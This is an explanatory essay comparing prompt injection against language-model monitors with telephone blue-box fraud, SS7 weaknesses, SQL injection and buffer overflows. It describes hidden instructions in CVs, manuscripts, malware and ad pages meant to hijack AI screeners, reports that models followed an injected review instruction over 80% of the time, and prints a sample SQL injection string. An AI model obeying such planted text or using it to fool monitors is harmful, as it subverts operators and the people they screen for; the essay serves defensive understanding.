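# In-band signaling flaws in language-model monitors that read untrusted text

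## What is an in-band signaling flaw, and why would a monitor have one?

In-band signaling means sending control over the same channel as data. Control is information that tells a system what to do. Data is information that the system carries, stores or examines but does not treat as instructions. A channel is any path by which information reaches the system, such as a telephone line, a web form or a program's input. Sharing a channel saves effort, but it becomes a security flaw when someone who should supply only data can write something that the system treats as control. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes how callers on the American telephone network of the 1960s could make free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone. The alternative, out-of-band signaling, sends control over a channel that the person supplying the data cannot write to.

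The same flaw appears in a newer kind of system, the language-model monitor. A monitor examines text or actions and returns a verdict, such as allow, block or flag. A gaming forum might use one to find posts about cheating, and a shopping site might use one to find fake reviews. The monitor's policy is the set of rules its operator wants it to apply. Much of what a monitor examines is untrusted text, meaning that an attacker may have written some or all of it. If the policy and the untrusted text reach the monitor over the same channel, the author of the text can address the monitor directly.

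Suppose a hospital uses a monitor to screen applications for a nursing post. The monitor should approve applicants for interview if they have a current license and at least five years' experience, and reject everyone else. One applicant has a license but only two years' experience. The CV gives both facts truthfully, but it also contains a sentence telling the screening software to approve the application. If the monitor returns "approve" because of that sentence, part of the CV has worked as control, although the hospital meant all of it as data.

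David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a similar case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, where a candidate hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. This is called prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow the text's author instead of the model's operator. The applicant can do this by sending the hospital a CV, without any access to its computers.

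### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads its whole input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. It computes which token is likely to come next, adds that token to the end and repeats the step. Chat programs hide this sequence from their users. A developer gives the program a list of separate messages, each labeled with its source. A template then converts the list into a single sequence, with special tokens marking where each message starts, as Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* explains. In the hospital's case, the sequence begins with the policy and continues with the CV, and the model predicts the verdict after both. The applicant's sentence and the employer's rules are both in English and use the same vocabulary of tokens. David C concludes that a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions,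 "only ever 'next token'". Developers do train models to treat the marked parts differently, but how well this separates them is disputed.

It helps to write the verdict as V(p, x), where p is the policy and x is the untrusted text. The notation has two arguments, and so do the products. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a pair of models that take a policy and a piece of content as two inputs and return a conclusion along with the reasoning behind it. Inside the model, however, there is one input. If t is the template that joins the pieces and f is the model, then

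V(p, x) = f(t(p, x)),

and f receives only the joined sequence. The model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, warns that the model will not work correctly outside the company's own chat format. The policies that OpenAI later published for use with these models are themselves structured as prompts, so the control is ordinary text as well.

A monitor doesn't have to read its policy in the same input as the text it judges. For an older kind of safety classifier, developers label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under some policy and train a model to reproduce the labels. OpenAI points out that the classifier never sees the policy. An applicant could still write a CV that such a classifier gets wrong, but the input would contain no written instructions for the CV to override. The drawback is that changing the policy means retraining the classifier. When the policy is written in the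 input, the operator can edit a paragraph and apply the new rule at once, which matters when a kind of harm is new or examples are scarce, but the policy then shares a channel with the untrusted text. OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

### Hijacking and deception

The correct verdict on the nursing application is "reject", because the applicant has two years' experience and the policy requires five. The CV could produce "approve" instead in two different ways.

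In hijacking, untrusted text changes which task the monitor carries out. The CV truthfully gives two years' experience, but the added sentence makes the monitor return the answer it specifies instead of comparing the experience with the rule. In deception, the monitor carries out its own task, but the text leads it to a wrong verdict. In this case, the CV contains no instruction but falsely claims seven years' experience, and the monitor correctly finds that seven is more than five.

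One way to tell deception from hijacking is to keep the CV fixed and change the policy to p′, which also requires fluent Portuguese, a skill the CV does not mention. A deceived monitor returns "reject", because it still applies the policy it is given. A completely hijacked monitor returns "approve" again, as it would under any policy, so V(p, x) no longer depends on p. Partial hijacking, where the sentence only tilts the verdict, would be harder to detect this way.

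A second test keeps the policy fixed and edits the text. *TrustJev* (2026), a paper on decisions that combine a trusted policy with outside evidence, names two requirements. The first is policy authority, which means that inserting an instruction should not change the decision if the relevant facts stay the same. The second is evidence responsiveness, which means that the decision should change when a change in the facts alters the correct answer. For the hospital, deleting the sentence addressed to the software should not change the verdict, but raising the applicant's true experience from two years to six should change it.

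People can fail in the same two ways. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from an Austrian computer emergency team, describes a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with a vague request to handle it. The executive wanted the secretary to assess the email, but the secretary misunderstood the task and took the request as an order to do what the email demanded. A secretary who had assessed the email carefully but judged it genuine would instead have been deceived.

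Hijacking and deception need different remedies. Better separation of control from data might stop the CV from replacing the hospital's policy, but it would not help with an invented job. For that, Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) lists background checks, reference calls, skills tests and trial projects, which all provide information from outside the CV. The same article puts hidden prompts and stuffed keywords in a gray area short of outright falsification, and some sentences are hard to classify as hijacking or deception. A line calling the applicant outstanding, for example, could be a boast or a cue for the software. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reports a related difficulty. Filters that try to separate malicious inputs from ordinary ones find well-developed attacks as hard to detect as lies, and they often lack the context they need. Whether the distinction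 holds in such cases is an open question, but it is still usable in clear ones.

### Why a monitor cannot ignore the text

Once engineers moved the telephone network's control signals elsewhere, as Schneier puts it, it did not matter how much anyone whistled into the phone. Engineers lost nothing by keeping the switch from responding to sound on the line, because the correct route for a call never depended on what the callers said.

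A monitor that ignored x would be safe from hijacking but useless, because it would return the same verdict on every CV. The operator needs x to affect the verdict only through the facts it supplies. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of resistance to prompt injection, is slightly more permissive. It lets untrusted content supply relevant information and even task-specific guidance, but instructions in that content cannot by themselves authorize a departure from what the user and the system asked for.

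That rule is easy to state but hard to implement, because a single sentence can contain both facts and instructions. Suppose the nursing applicant writes, "Please count my three years as a volunteer medic toward the experience requirement." The applicant is reporting a fact, making a request and proposing a reading of the policy. A human recruiter would use the fact, note the request and decide independently whether to accept the reading. A filter that deleted every request from the CV would also delete the fact.

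Sometimes the instruction is itself a relevant fact. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times, quotes a recruiter who rejects any candidate whose CV contains hidden text. If the hospital adopted that rule, the sentence addressed to the software should count against the applicant. The monitor would then have to treat the sentence as evidence of manipulation without obeying it. Deleting the sentence before the monitor runs would remove both the threat and the evidence.

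Putting a second language model in front of the first to screen for injected instructions only moves the problem, because the second model is also a monitor and has to read the same hostile text. Schneier notes in passing that someone then has to secure that model as well.

Applicants who would fail the policy also have more to gain by addressing the software than those who clearly meet it, and they need to change only a single output. A monitor is therefore likely to receive more hostile text than, say, a translation program would from the same pile of documents.

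### Documented cases

People already write text for AI readers, and it is much easier to count the attempts than to find out whether they worked. Greenhouse, a hiring platform that processes some 300 million applications a year, estimated for The Star's article that 1% of the CVs it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick of this sort. The staffing company ManpowerGroup reported hidden text in roughly 10% of the CVs it scans with AI, though its head of data science told The Independent that the share of all CVs was probably in single digits. Hidden text also includes plain keywords, so neither figure is a count of attempted hijackings. One graduate got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts, but this is one person's account with no control for anything else that changed. Recruiters quoted in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks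 Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* deny that the tactic influences hiring software at all.

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research manuscripts, from 14 universities in eight countries, with hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for favorable reports, according to The Japan Times. The journal Nature then independently found 18, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Some people defended the instructions as traps for reviewers who were improperly using AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) rejects that defense because the instructions consistently served their authors' interests. That seems right, since a trap would not need to ask for praise. These counts do not show whether the instructions changed any reviews.

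Better evidence of an effect comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The organizers hid an instruction in every submitted paper, telling any language model that processed the file to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a chance match was extremely unlikely. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that most leading models complied more than 80% of the time in trials before the submission deadline. The organizers then used the phrases to identify 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models, and a person checked each one. The instruction was harmless and did not concern the assessment of the paper, so an instruction to give a better verdict might succeed less often. Still, the models treated text inside a document as instructions to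 follow, at a high rate and in ordinary use.

Compliance can also be much lower. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari (2026) studied instructions that people had planted on web pages and found that models followed them in at most 8% of cases. The rate was highest for smaller models given plain text, and keeping the structure of the page lowered it. The gap between 8% and 80% probably comes partly from what the instructions asked for, and neither number applies directly to a monitor.

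Another conference, NeurIPS 2026, used the same kind of trap, and it misled a human reviewer. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed a hidden instruction in a paper he was reviewing. Nothing in the document showed who had written the instruction, and Auer assumed that the paper's authors had planted it and at first rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden prompts in a second paper.

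Malware authors have tried to influence monitors in the strict sense, meaning models whose verdict decides whether a program counts as dangerous. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) examined a program containing text meant to make an AI analyst report it as clean. An anonymous user had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, in early June 2025. Check Point tested it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. The program was crude and half finished, so its failure is weak evidence about what a more careful author could do. A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a far more capable program, which the company links to North Korea, with text designed to make an AI analyst give up before reaching a verdict. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether the text works.

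In a similar case from advertising, the security group Unit 42 found a scam sales page with hidden text addressed to automated ad reviewers. It reported the page in December 2025 as the first real-world example it knew of. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, adds that the group knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad-checking system in use.

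## How did telephone networks move control signals out of the caller's reach?

Telephone engineers originally put control signals in the voice channel because the channel was already there. A trunk is a circuit between two telephone exchanges, the offices whose switches connect calls. Equipment at each end has to signal when a call begins, which number the caller wants and when someone hangs up. On short lines, engineers did this by interrupting a direct current. Many long-distance trunks were too long for that method or had no conductor for direct current, so they needed another kind of signal. *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (Weaver and Newell, 1954) describes the solution that the Bell System, AT&T's group of telephone companies, preferred for dialing across the United States.

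Bell already had ways to keep the signals apart from speech. It could send them over a telegraph channel, but that required an extra channel. Some transmission equipment could send a 3,700 Hz tone just outside the voice band, but many trunks did not use it. In-band signaling worked on any line good enough for speech, took no additional bandwidth and needed no new equipment along the route. Weaver and Newell also pointed out that most calls do not need speech and signals at the same time, so sharing the channel seemed to have very little drawback.

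### A steady tone for an idle line

The system used a single tone, at 2,600 Hz in its newer version, which was either on or off in each direction. A call went through four steps.

1. While the trunk was idle, each end sent a steady tone to the other.
2. To seize the trunk for a call, the calling end stopped its tone. Relays at the far end released, and the far exchange got ready to receive a number.
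3. The calling end sent the number, either as short bursts of the same tone that matched the pulses of a rotary dial, or through a separate and faster system that used a pair of tones for each digit.
4. When someone answered, the far end stopped its own tone. When either person hung up, the tone from that end came back.

Both tones were off during the conversation. A returning tone meant that the call was over, so the receivers had to stay connected to the line while people talked. Speech can contain energy at 2,600 Hz, and if a receiver detected the tone in someone's speech by mistake, it could cut the call off.

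### Guard action

The main protection was guard action, which compared the energy at the signaling frequency with the energy in the rest of the voice band. The receiver turned the sound in a narrow band around 2,600 Hz into one voltage, S, and nearly all the other sound on the line into an opposing voltage, G. It operated only when

S − G > θ,

where θ is the smallest net voltage that would work the relay. Speech usually spreads its energy over many frequencies, which makes G large. A pure tone produces almost no G.

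Weaver and Newell expressed the strength of the guard relative to the signal as a guard ratio, and found 6 to 10 decibels practical, a factor of about two to three in voltage. A stronger guard would have rejected more speech, but it would also have blocked more genuine signals, because noise on the line added to the guard. The receiver also limited the effect of loud sounds and rejected tones that were too short.

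To choose the signaling frequency, the engineers built nearly identical receivers that responded to different frequencies, from 800 to 2,600 Hz, and installed them in New York on trunks to six cities. They tested each frequency on about 20,000 calls, except 800 Hz, which they tested on about 9,000. False signals became much rarer as the frequency rose, so Bell used the highest frequency that a line could reliably carry. On some lines that was only 1,600 Hz, and speech set off a simple receiver too often at that frequency. For conversations on those lines, the engineers raised the guard ratio from 6 to 10 decibels and required a tone to last 100 milliseconds, twice as long as at 2,600 Hz.

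Vowels caused most of the mistakes. At 2,600 Hz, the long "e" in "feet" caused over 90% of the mistakes due to speech, because a sustained "e" can have a lot of high-frequency energy and very little between 500 and 2,000 Hz, where the guard was effective. In separate observations of 2,600 Hz receivers, the engineers tried to find the cause of each of 69 false signals. Speech caused 48, electrical disturbances in the circuit caused 10, adults whistling caused two, and a stray burst of tone caused one. The cause of the other eight was uncertain.

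This work made the receiver good at rejecting accidental imitations of the tone. The engineers tuned it using sounds sampled from ordinary calls, where nobody was trying to produce the tone. But the inequality depends only on the sound, not on who made it, so a caller who played a clean 2,600 Hz tone would pass the test just as Bell's own equipment did. A larger sample of ordinary calls would not have revealed this problem. Training a language model to separate instructions from data is a comparable defense, because the model also has to rely on features of its input.

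### The blue box

A blue box was a small device with 12 or 13 buttons that reproduced the network's tones. According to Gum and Oxford's 1978 article *Fun with Dick and Jane*, published in the Bell System's magazine, the name comes from the color of the first one found, in 1961.

The user typically began by dialing a toll-free number, so the local exchange recorded a free call. Before anyone answered, the user played a 2,600 Hz tone into the telephone. The far end of the trunk responded as if the caller had hung up, but the local exchange kept the line open. When the tone stopped, the far end treated this as the start of a new call and waited for a number. The user could then play the tones for any number in the network, and the bill would still show only the toll-free call.

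Bell put its provable losses from electronic fraud at about a million dollars a year. That was a small part of the $27 million it lost to all long-distance fraud in 1977. Most of that fraud used methods that needed no electronics, such as charging calls to invalid credit cards. Gum and Oxford cautioned that the true losses from electronic fraud could be many times higher, because a successful blue box call looked like an ordinary call in the records.

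AT&T could not quickly replace the signaling equipment on its long-distance trunks, so it concentrated on finding the people who used the trunks for fraud. From the 1960s it ran automatic test units on trunks to measure how common the fraud was, and staff searched billing printouts. *Hackers Before There Were 'Hackers'* (Rosenbaum, 1973) reported that by 1973 AT&T's security teams were combining special computer programs with pulse-measuring equipment and surveillance. In 1976 the authorities arrested 160 users of devices for this fraud, and courts convicted 144 of them.

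Testimony to a national commission on wiretapping, reprinted in Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991), shows how laborious detection was. A lawyer for a Nevada telephone company explained that some customers appeared to be talking to an airline's toll-free line for up to half an hour, which was implausible. The false tones had hidden where the calls went, but not how long they lasted. Between April and October 1973 the company passed about 32 suspicious telephone numbers to the FBI, which led to five prosecutions. To prove who was using a blue box, agents waited nearby with a search warrant until the company confirmed that a device was on the line. The FBI agent in charge thought this would be almost impossible in the apartment buildings of a large city, and AT&T's attorney agreed that most cases lacked such favorable circumstances. Detection could deter people, but anyone who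 could make the tones could still control a trunk.

### A separate channel for signals

Common-channel signaling put control signals out of callers' reach by taking them off the voice trunks. In the Bell version, described in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Dahlbom and Ryan, 1978), high-speed data links between the exchanges' computers carried all the signaling and network control information. These links were "completely independent" of the paths that customers used to talk. Each link served many trunks, which is why the channel was called "common".

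When a customer dialed a long-distance number, the local exchange could now send the number in a digital message over the data link, and the far exchange replied over the same link. The voice trunk carried only the conversation. No equipment on it responded to a 2,600 Hz tone, so the other person could hear a blue box, but it had no effect on the call. Removing the tone detectors also ended the older problem of vowel sounds accidentally disconnecting calls.

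Callers kept limited control. Keypad tones still travel over the customer's voice line, but only to the local exchange, which accepts the requests any customer may make and charges for them. Unlike the blue box, these tones do not give the customer the powers of another exchange.

Blue-box fraud was one reason for the change, but probably not the main one, because Bell would have had a good business case for the new system without it. *Common Channel Signaling Systems*, published in the industry journal Lenkurt Demodulator in April 1973, listed protection against billing losses from unauthorized tones as a benefit, after better transmission quality and a lighter load on radio links. Dahlbom and Ryan emphasized faster signaling and a much larger signal capacity, which made new services possible. Setting up a call with tones could occupy a trunk for 10 to 15 seconds even if nobody answered.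 With a separate signaling link, the exchanges could find out whether the called line was free before they occupied a trunk.

The change was also gradual. The first link, between exchanges in Madison and Chicago, opened in May 1976, according to an overview by Ritchie and Menard (1978), also titled *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*. The paper on implementation planning in the same journal issue reported that two years later Bell was converting many of its older long-distance exchanges but still only studying how to extend the system to local ones. Blue boxes still worked on calls that crossed a trunk with the old equipment, and some of those trunks remained until the late 1980s.

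### Trust between operators

An international standard called Signaling System 7, or SS7, later replaced Bell's version. Standards bodies defined it in 1980, and American companies began to install it in 1988, according to *Voice Networking*, an online reference page. SS7 kept callers away from the signals, but its designers assumed that anyone who could send a signaling message was a legitimate operator. The digital rights group EFF points out that the protocol doesn't authenticate senders or encrypt messages.

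That assumption became dangerous as more companies joined the network. When a mobile customer travels, the home operator needs to know which exchange is serving the phone in order to deliver a call, so SS7 has messages for requesting this information. Someone with access to the signaling network can send the same request to find out roughly where the customer is. An attacker can also send messages that reroute calls and texts in order to intercept them. The attacker is again imitating a legitimate signal, but from inside the separate channel.

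The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, reviewed the history of the problem in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Requests Comment on Implementation of Measures* (2024). A television program demonstrated how to track a phone through SS7 in April 2016. In March 2017 an advisory council to the FCC recommended firewalls, monitoring and filtering, and large operators told the commission the following year that they had adopted them. The council named location tracking as one of the main motives for attacks in 2018, but noted that the method usually reveals a city or district rather than exact coordinates. Operators had also been leasing out global titles, the addresses that route signaling messages, which can let outsiders use them. In March 2024 the FCC was still asking whether anyone had used a leased American address to track people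 in the United States.

Diameter, a newer protocol that provides the same services, has similar weaknesses. An attacker can pose as a foreign operator whose customers are roaming. Firewalls help, but they have to decide which messages look legitimate, so operators again have to detect imitations.

According to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026), a report commissioned by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in June 2022 that American networks could be "readily compromised from anywhere in the world". CISA kept the report from the public until EPIC, a privacy organization, sued in 2025 and released a redacted copy in November 2026. The report covers both SS7 and Diameter, and EPIC says attackers still exploit the weaknesses. However, a former official told Gallagher that the Salt Typhoon hackers, who broke into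 at least nine American providers, used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to get in.

An attacker can also take over equipment that an honest operator owns. In November 2026 the security company Enea described a group called SilentAir that had compromised equipment inside Asian mobile operators and intercepted texts, including login codes (Daws, 2026, *Enea identifies SilentAir spying on Asian mobile operators*). The main targets were subscribers in Taiwan (Kovacs, 2026, *SilentAir Hackers Intercept Calls, SMS From Inside Mobile Networks*). Authentication between operators would do little against such an intruder, because the messages would come from a genuine member of the network.

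### Why the separation was possible

None of these later attacks let callers control the network with sounds again. That part of the fix lasted because a switch needed only the number, the state of the line and the length of the call, and never had to interpret the conversation.

Suppose instead that a law had required switches to disconnect any call in which the speakers were planning a fraud. The switch would have had to analyze their speech, so the speakers could have influenced its decision by choosing their words, even if a separate channel protected the route, the bill and the wording of the rule.

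## How did software stop data from being executed as commands?

A telephone switch could ignore the conversation on the line, but a database cannot ignore what a user types because it often has to search for that text. Programmers had to include the user's text in the command without letting it change the command. The command is usually a query in SQL, a language for telling a database which records to return or change.

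### A query built by joining strings

Suppose the hospital's website lets nursing applicants check their progress by entering a surname and a PIN. The program behind the page holds a query with two gaps and pastes the applicant's text into them. An applicant called Reyes with the PIN 4417 produces this query:

```
SELECT status FROM applications
WHERE surname = 'Reyes' AND pin = '4417'
```

Before the database runs the query, it parses it, which means working out its grammatical structure. The result is a parse tree. For the condition after WHERE, the tree has AND at the top and a comparison on each branch:

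```
AND
├── surname = 'Reyes'
└── pin = '4417'
```

Both comparisons must be true, so the database returns the status of one application. Now suppose that someone who doesn't know the PIN types `' OR 'a'='a` into the PIN box. The program pastes it in as before:

```
SELECT status FROM applications
WHERE surname = 'Reyes' AND pin = '' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark at the start of the input closes the quotation that the programmer opened, so the database reads the next part as SQL. Because SQL groups AND before OR, the tree is now different:

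```
OR
├── AND
│   ├── surname = 'Reyes'
│   └── pin = ''
└── 'a' = 'a'
```

The lower branch is always true, so every record meets the condition and the database returns every applicant's status. This attack, called SQL injection, worked because the program sent its instructions and the visitor's text in one string, with nothing to mark where one ended and the other began.

Su and Wassermann's *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* takes as its example a login page with the same weakness. It also mentions a real case from 2005 in which a similar flaw in a university's admissions site let an attacker retrieve personal information about any of several hundred thousand applicants.

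### Injection as a change to the tree

Programmers already had many ways to filter suspicious input by 2006, when Su and Wassermann published their paper, but nobody had formally defined what the filters were supposed to stop. Their definition uses the parse tree. Let P be a program that builds a query q by joining fixed strings with the inputs i₁, …, iₙ, so that

q = P(i₁, …, iₙ).

The program may pass an input through a filter first, so fₖ(iₖ) is the version of input k that ends up in the query. Let U be the set of grammatical elements that the programmer allows an input to be, such as a piece of quoted text or a number. Then q is an injection attack if

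1. q has a valid parse tree, and
2. for at least one input, fₖ(iₖ) appears in q but no node of the tree both belongs to U and covers exactly that input.

The PIN 4417 passes because it is the whole content of one quoted string. The input `' OR 'a'='a` fails because it starts at the end of one quoted string, runs across the OR and stops inside another, so no single node in the parse tree covers exactly that text. The requirement for a valid tree excludes inputs that only make the query fail with an error.

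The definition doesn't depend on whether the words look dangerous. Su and Wassermann point out that "DROP TABLE employee" could be a command to delete a table or just quoted text, depending on its place in the query. A list of forbidden words would get one of these cases wrong.

A program called SQLCHECK implements the definition. It puts a marker before and after each input, follows the markers into the finished query, and checks that everything between a pair of markers forms one permitted element. In tests on five web applications, each written in two programming languages, SQLCHECK blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests in each language, taking about three milliseconds per query.

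The attacks came from real exploits, but nobody had designed them to defeat SQLCHECK. Su and Wassermann themselves identified an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defense. The markers were random four-letter strings that were not dictionary words, which left about 385,000 possibilities. An attacker could try them all to find the right strings and then forge a boundary. Su and Wassermann proposed looking for the markers inside each input and neutralizing them before parsing.

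### Fixing the query before the data arrives

A prepared statement does not need markers, because the database parses the query before it receives any input. The programmer writes the query with numbered slots:

```
SELECT status FROM applications
WHERE surname = $1 AND pin = $2
```

PostgreSQL's *Overview*, which documents how programs communicate with that widely used database, describes three steps for running a query. In the parse step, the server turns the text of the query into a prepared statement, whose slots may still be empty. In the bind step, the program supplies the values. In the execute step, the server runs the completed statement. The tree already has AND at the top and a slot on each branch before the server receives "Reyes", so no value can add an OR.

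If someone now enters `' OR 'a'='a` as the PIN, the server searches for an application with exactly those characters as its PIN and finds none. This method, called parameterization, fixes the structure of a command before inserting data, so the data can only fill slots. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, gives a similar example and concludes that with this method the database "will always distinguish between code and data".

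The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let c be the programmer's fixed text and x the user's input. A program that joins strings computes

run(parse(c + x)),

while a prepared statement computes

run(fill(parse(c), x)).

In the prepared version, x never passes through the parser.

The query and the values still travel over the same connection, so their separation is less physical than in the telephone network and depends on the message format. Each message starts with a byte for its type and four bytes for its length. The server finds the end of the message by counting bytes, so a quotation mark or semicolon in a value cannot end it early. In effect, the values have their own channel, and someone who controls only a value cannot write to the channel that carries the query.

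According to PostgreSQL's *PREPARE*, the server may choose a faster way to find the records once it knows the values, but by then it has already parsed and analyzed the statement. SQL also has an EXECUTE command for running a prepared statement, and the original flaw returns if a program builds that command by joining strings.

### Why escaping was weaker

An older defense, called escaping, keeps the single string but alters any characters in the input that have a special meaning. In SQL, a program can double each quotation mark, which tells the database to read it as an ordinary character. The attack on the PIN box then produces

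```
pin = ''' OR ''a''=''a'
```

which is one long piece of quoted text and matches nothing. Escaping therefore works here. To work everywhere, though, it has to identify every special character in every context, and it has to read the string in exactly the same way as the database.

Su and Wassermann show how context can defeat escaping. In their example, a shop's website lists the credit cards a customer has saved, and the program escapes all quotation marks by doubling them. But it identifies the type of card by a number, and numbers in SQL are written without quotation marks. A visitor who enters `2 OR 1=1` as the card type gets everyone's card numbers without using any character that the program escapes. Banning quotation marks would not have helped either, and it would have rejected names like O'Brian.

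Even a database's own escaping functions can fail. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) describes a flaw that affected every supported version of PostgreSQL until February 2025. Computers receive text as bytes, and some byte sequences do not form valid characters. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-1094* explains that an attacker could place the byte for a quotation mark inside an invalid character. The escaping functions did not neutralize that byte, but psql, PostgreSQL's command-line program, could still read it as a quotation mark. The attacker could then use psql to run commands on the host computer.

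According to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025), an attacker could exploit the escaping functions only if a program used their output to build input for psql. The advisory also covers a similar weakness in PostgreSQL's command-line utilities under certain text encodings. Rapid7 found the PostgreSQL flaw while studying attacks on BeyondTrust, whose products give staff remote access to computers. In every scenario Rapid7 tested, an attacker who used a known BeyondTrust flaw to take over those products also had to exploit the PostgreSQL flaw.

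Some prepared statements actually rely on escaping. PDO, a common library for connecting PHP websites to databases, imitates prepared statements by default when it works with MySQL databases. It escapes the values, pastes them into the slots and sends MySQL the finished string. To find the slots, it has to parse the query itself, because a question mark can mark a slot or be part of a comment. The security researcher hashkitten found text that PDO and MySQL parsed differently, which let an attacker create a slot where the programmer had not put one (*A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements*, 2025). The attack worked only when the programmer had also put some text into the query directly, such as a column name, and turning off the imitation stopped it.

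OWASP now strongly discourages escaping as the main defense. PostgreSQL's documentation for programmers calls it "tedious and error-prone" and recommends passing the values separately. According to David C, researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks didn't peak until around 2010, and better defaults made the flaw rare in websites only after a decade of breaches. In May 2026, though, the company that published hashkitten's research announced that anonymous visitors could exploit an SQL injection flaw in the core of Drupal, a popular system for building websites.

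### Inputs that do not fit a slot

A slot can hold a value, but not a part of the query that the server needs to parse it. OWASP's examples of such parts are table names, column names, and the choice of ascending or descending order. If the hospital's recruiters want to sort applications by date, the program should convert their choice to true or false and then add the matching SQL keyword itself. The recruiters' choice still affects the command, but only by selecting from options that the programmer wrote.

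Some programs need to accept more than that. Bugzilla, a bug tracker, lets users save and reuse search conditions. Su and Wassermann note that prepared statements cannot handle this, because the saved text is supposed to become part of the command. A condition that is always true is not an attack here, since it only shows the user more bug reports. Adding whole conditions to U lets their definition accommodate Bugzilla while still excluding a command to delete a table. The programmer has to decide in advance how much control to give users, and can use the grammar to state that decision exactly.

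An ordinary value can also do harm. OWASP warns that an attacker may replace a permitted value with one that belongs to someone else. If the hospital's page asked only for an application number, anyone could type a different number and read another applicant's status. The prepared statement would run as written, so the hospital would need a separate check on who is asking.

### Stored text that becomes a command later

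Suppose an applicant gives `Reyes' OR 'a'='a` as a surname. The hospital saves it with a prepared statement, so the database stores it harmlessly. Later, another program reads the surname from the database and inserts it directly into the text of a query for a staffing report. The quotation mark after `Reyes` now closes a quotation in that query, so the database treats the rest of the surname as part of the command.

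TechnicalInfo's *Second-order Code Injection*, an early white paper, describes second-order injection as placing malicious code in a data store from which a program may execute it later. Escaping the input before storing it does not prevent this. If a program escapes a quotation mark in a name by doubling it, the database stores a single one, so the escaping is gone by the time another program reads the name.

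The mistake is easy to make because the second program gets the name from the hospital's own database rather than from a visitor. It is also hard to find because each program looks correct on its own. Dahse and Holz, in *Static Detection of Second-Order Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*, presented the first automated method for finding such flaws by analyzing a program's code, years after prepared statements became available. SQLCHECK avoids the mistake by marking every input that goes into a query, whatever its source.

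A prepared statement protects only the query that uses it. The text is still untrusted when it comes out of the database, and every later program has to keep it separate from commands again. A monitor could create the same problem by copying a sentence from a CV into a summary that a second model then reads as part of its instructions.

### Marking memory as data

Programs written in languages such as C had a similar flaw at a lower level. A computer keeps both instructions and data in its memory as numbers, and early processors ran whatever numbers they reached. Suppose a web server reserves 200 bytes for a visitor's request and copies in a longer one without checking its length. The extra bytes overwrite the memory next to the reserved space, which is called a buffer overflow.

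The nearby memory often includes a return address, the location where the processor continues when the current part of the program finishes. An attacker could put machine instructions in the request and overwrite the return address with the location of those instructions. The processor would then run the attacker's data as a program.

Operating systems responded by making some memory non-executable. They mark the blocks of memory, called pages, that hold data, and the processor refuses to run instructions from those pages. Windows XP gained this protection with its second service pack, and versions of Linux and OpenBSD also had it by 2005 (Chen, Xu and colleagues, *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*). Like a prepared statement, the protection doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, because it applies to everything on a marked page, including harmless data such as a web address.

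But the overflow was still there, and attackers found other uses for it. They could overwrite the return address with the location of code that the computer already had permission to run, such as a function in a standard library. Return-oriented programming takes this further. The attacker finds many short pieces of existing code that each end with a return instruction, and supplies a list of their addresses. Each piece runs and then returns to the next address on the list, so the processor runs only legitimate code, but in an order its programmers never intended.

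One defense is control-flow integrity, which restricts a program to the jumps between instructions that its code allows. Piessens (2011), in *C and C++ vulnerability exploits and countermeasures*, lists both it and non-executable data as example defenses. Control-flow integrity would not stop the attacks that Chen and colleagues demonstrated, because they change the values that the program uses to make decisions and never divert it to an unexpected instruction.

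The paper calls these values non-control data. It uses "control data" only for values that determine which instruction the processor runs next, such as return addresses, not for all information that tells a system what to do. The clearest example is an SSH server, which lets people log in to a computer remotely. The program kept a variable called "authenticated", which started at zero and changed to one if the user gave a correct password. An oversized packet could trigger an error that overwrote the variable. The password check still failed, but the variable was no longer zero, so the program let the user in.

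In this test the researchers switched off a checksum that would have rejected their packet, but they noted that a published attack already included the calculation needed to pass it. They also attacked a file server, a Telnet server and two web servers. One web server checked that a requested address was safe, but the attack made it use a different address after the check. Each attack gave the attacker the same powers as a conventional attack on the same flaw.

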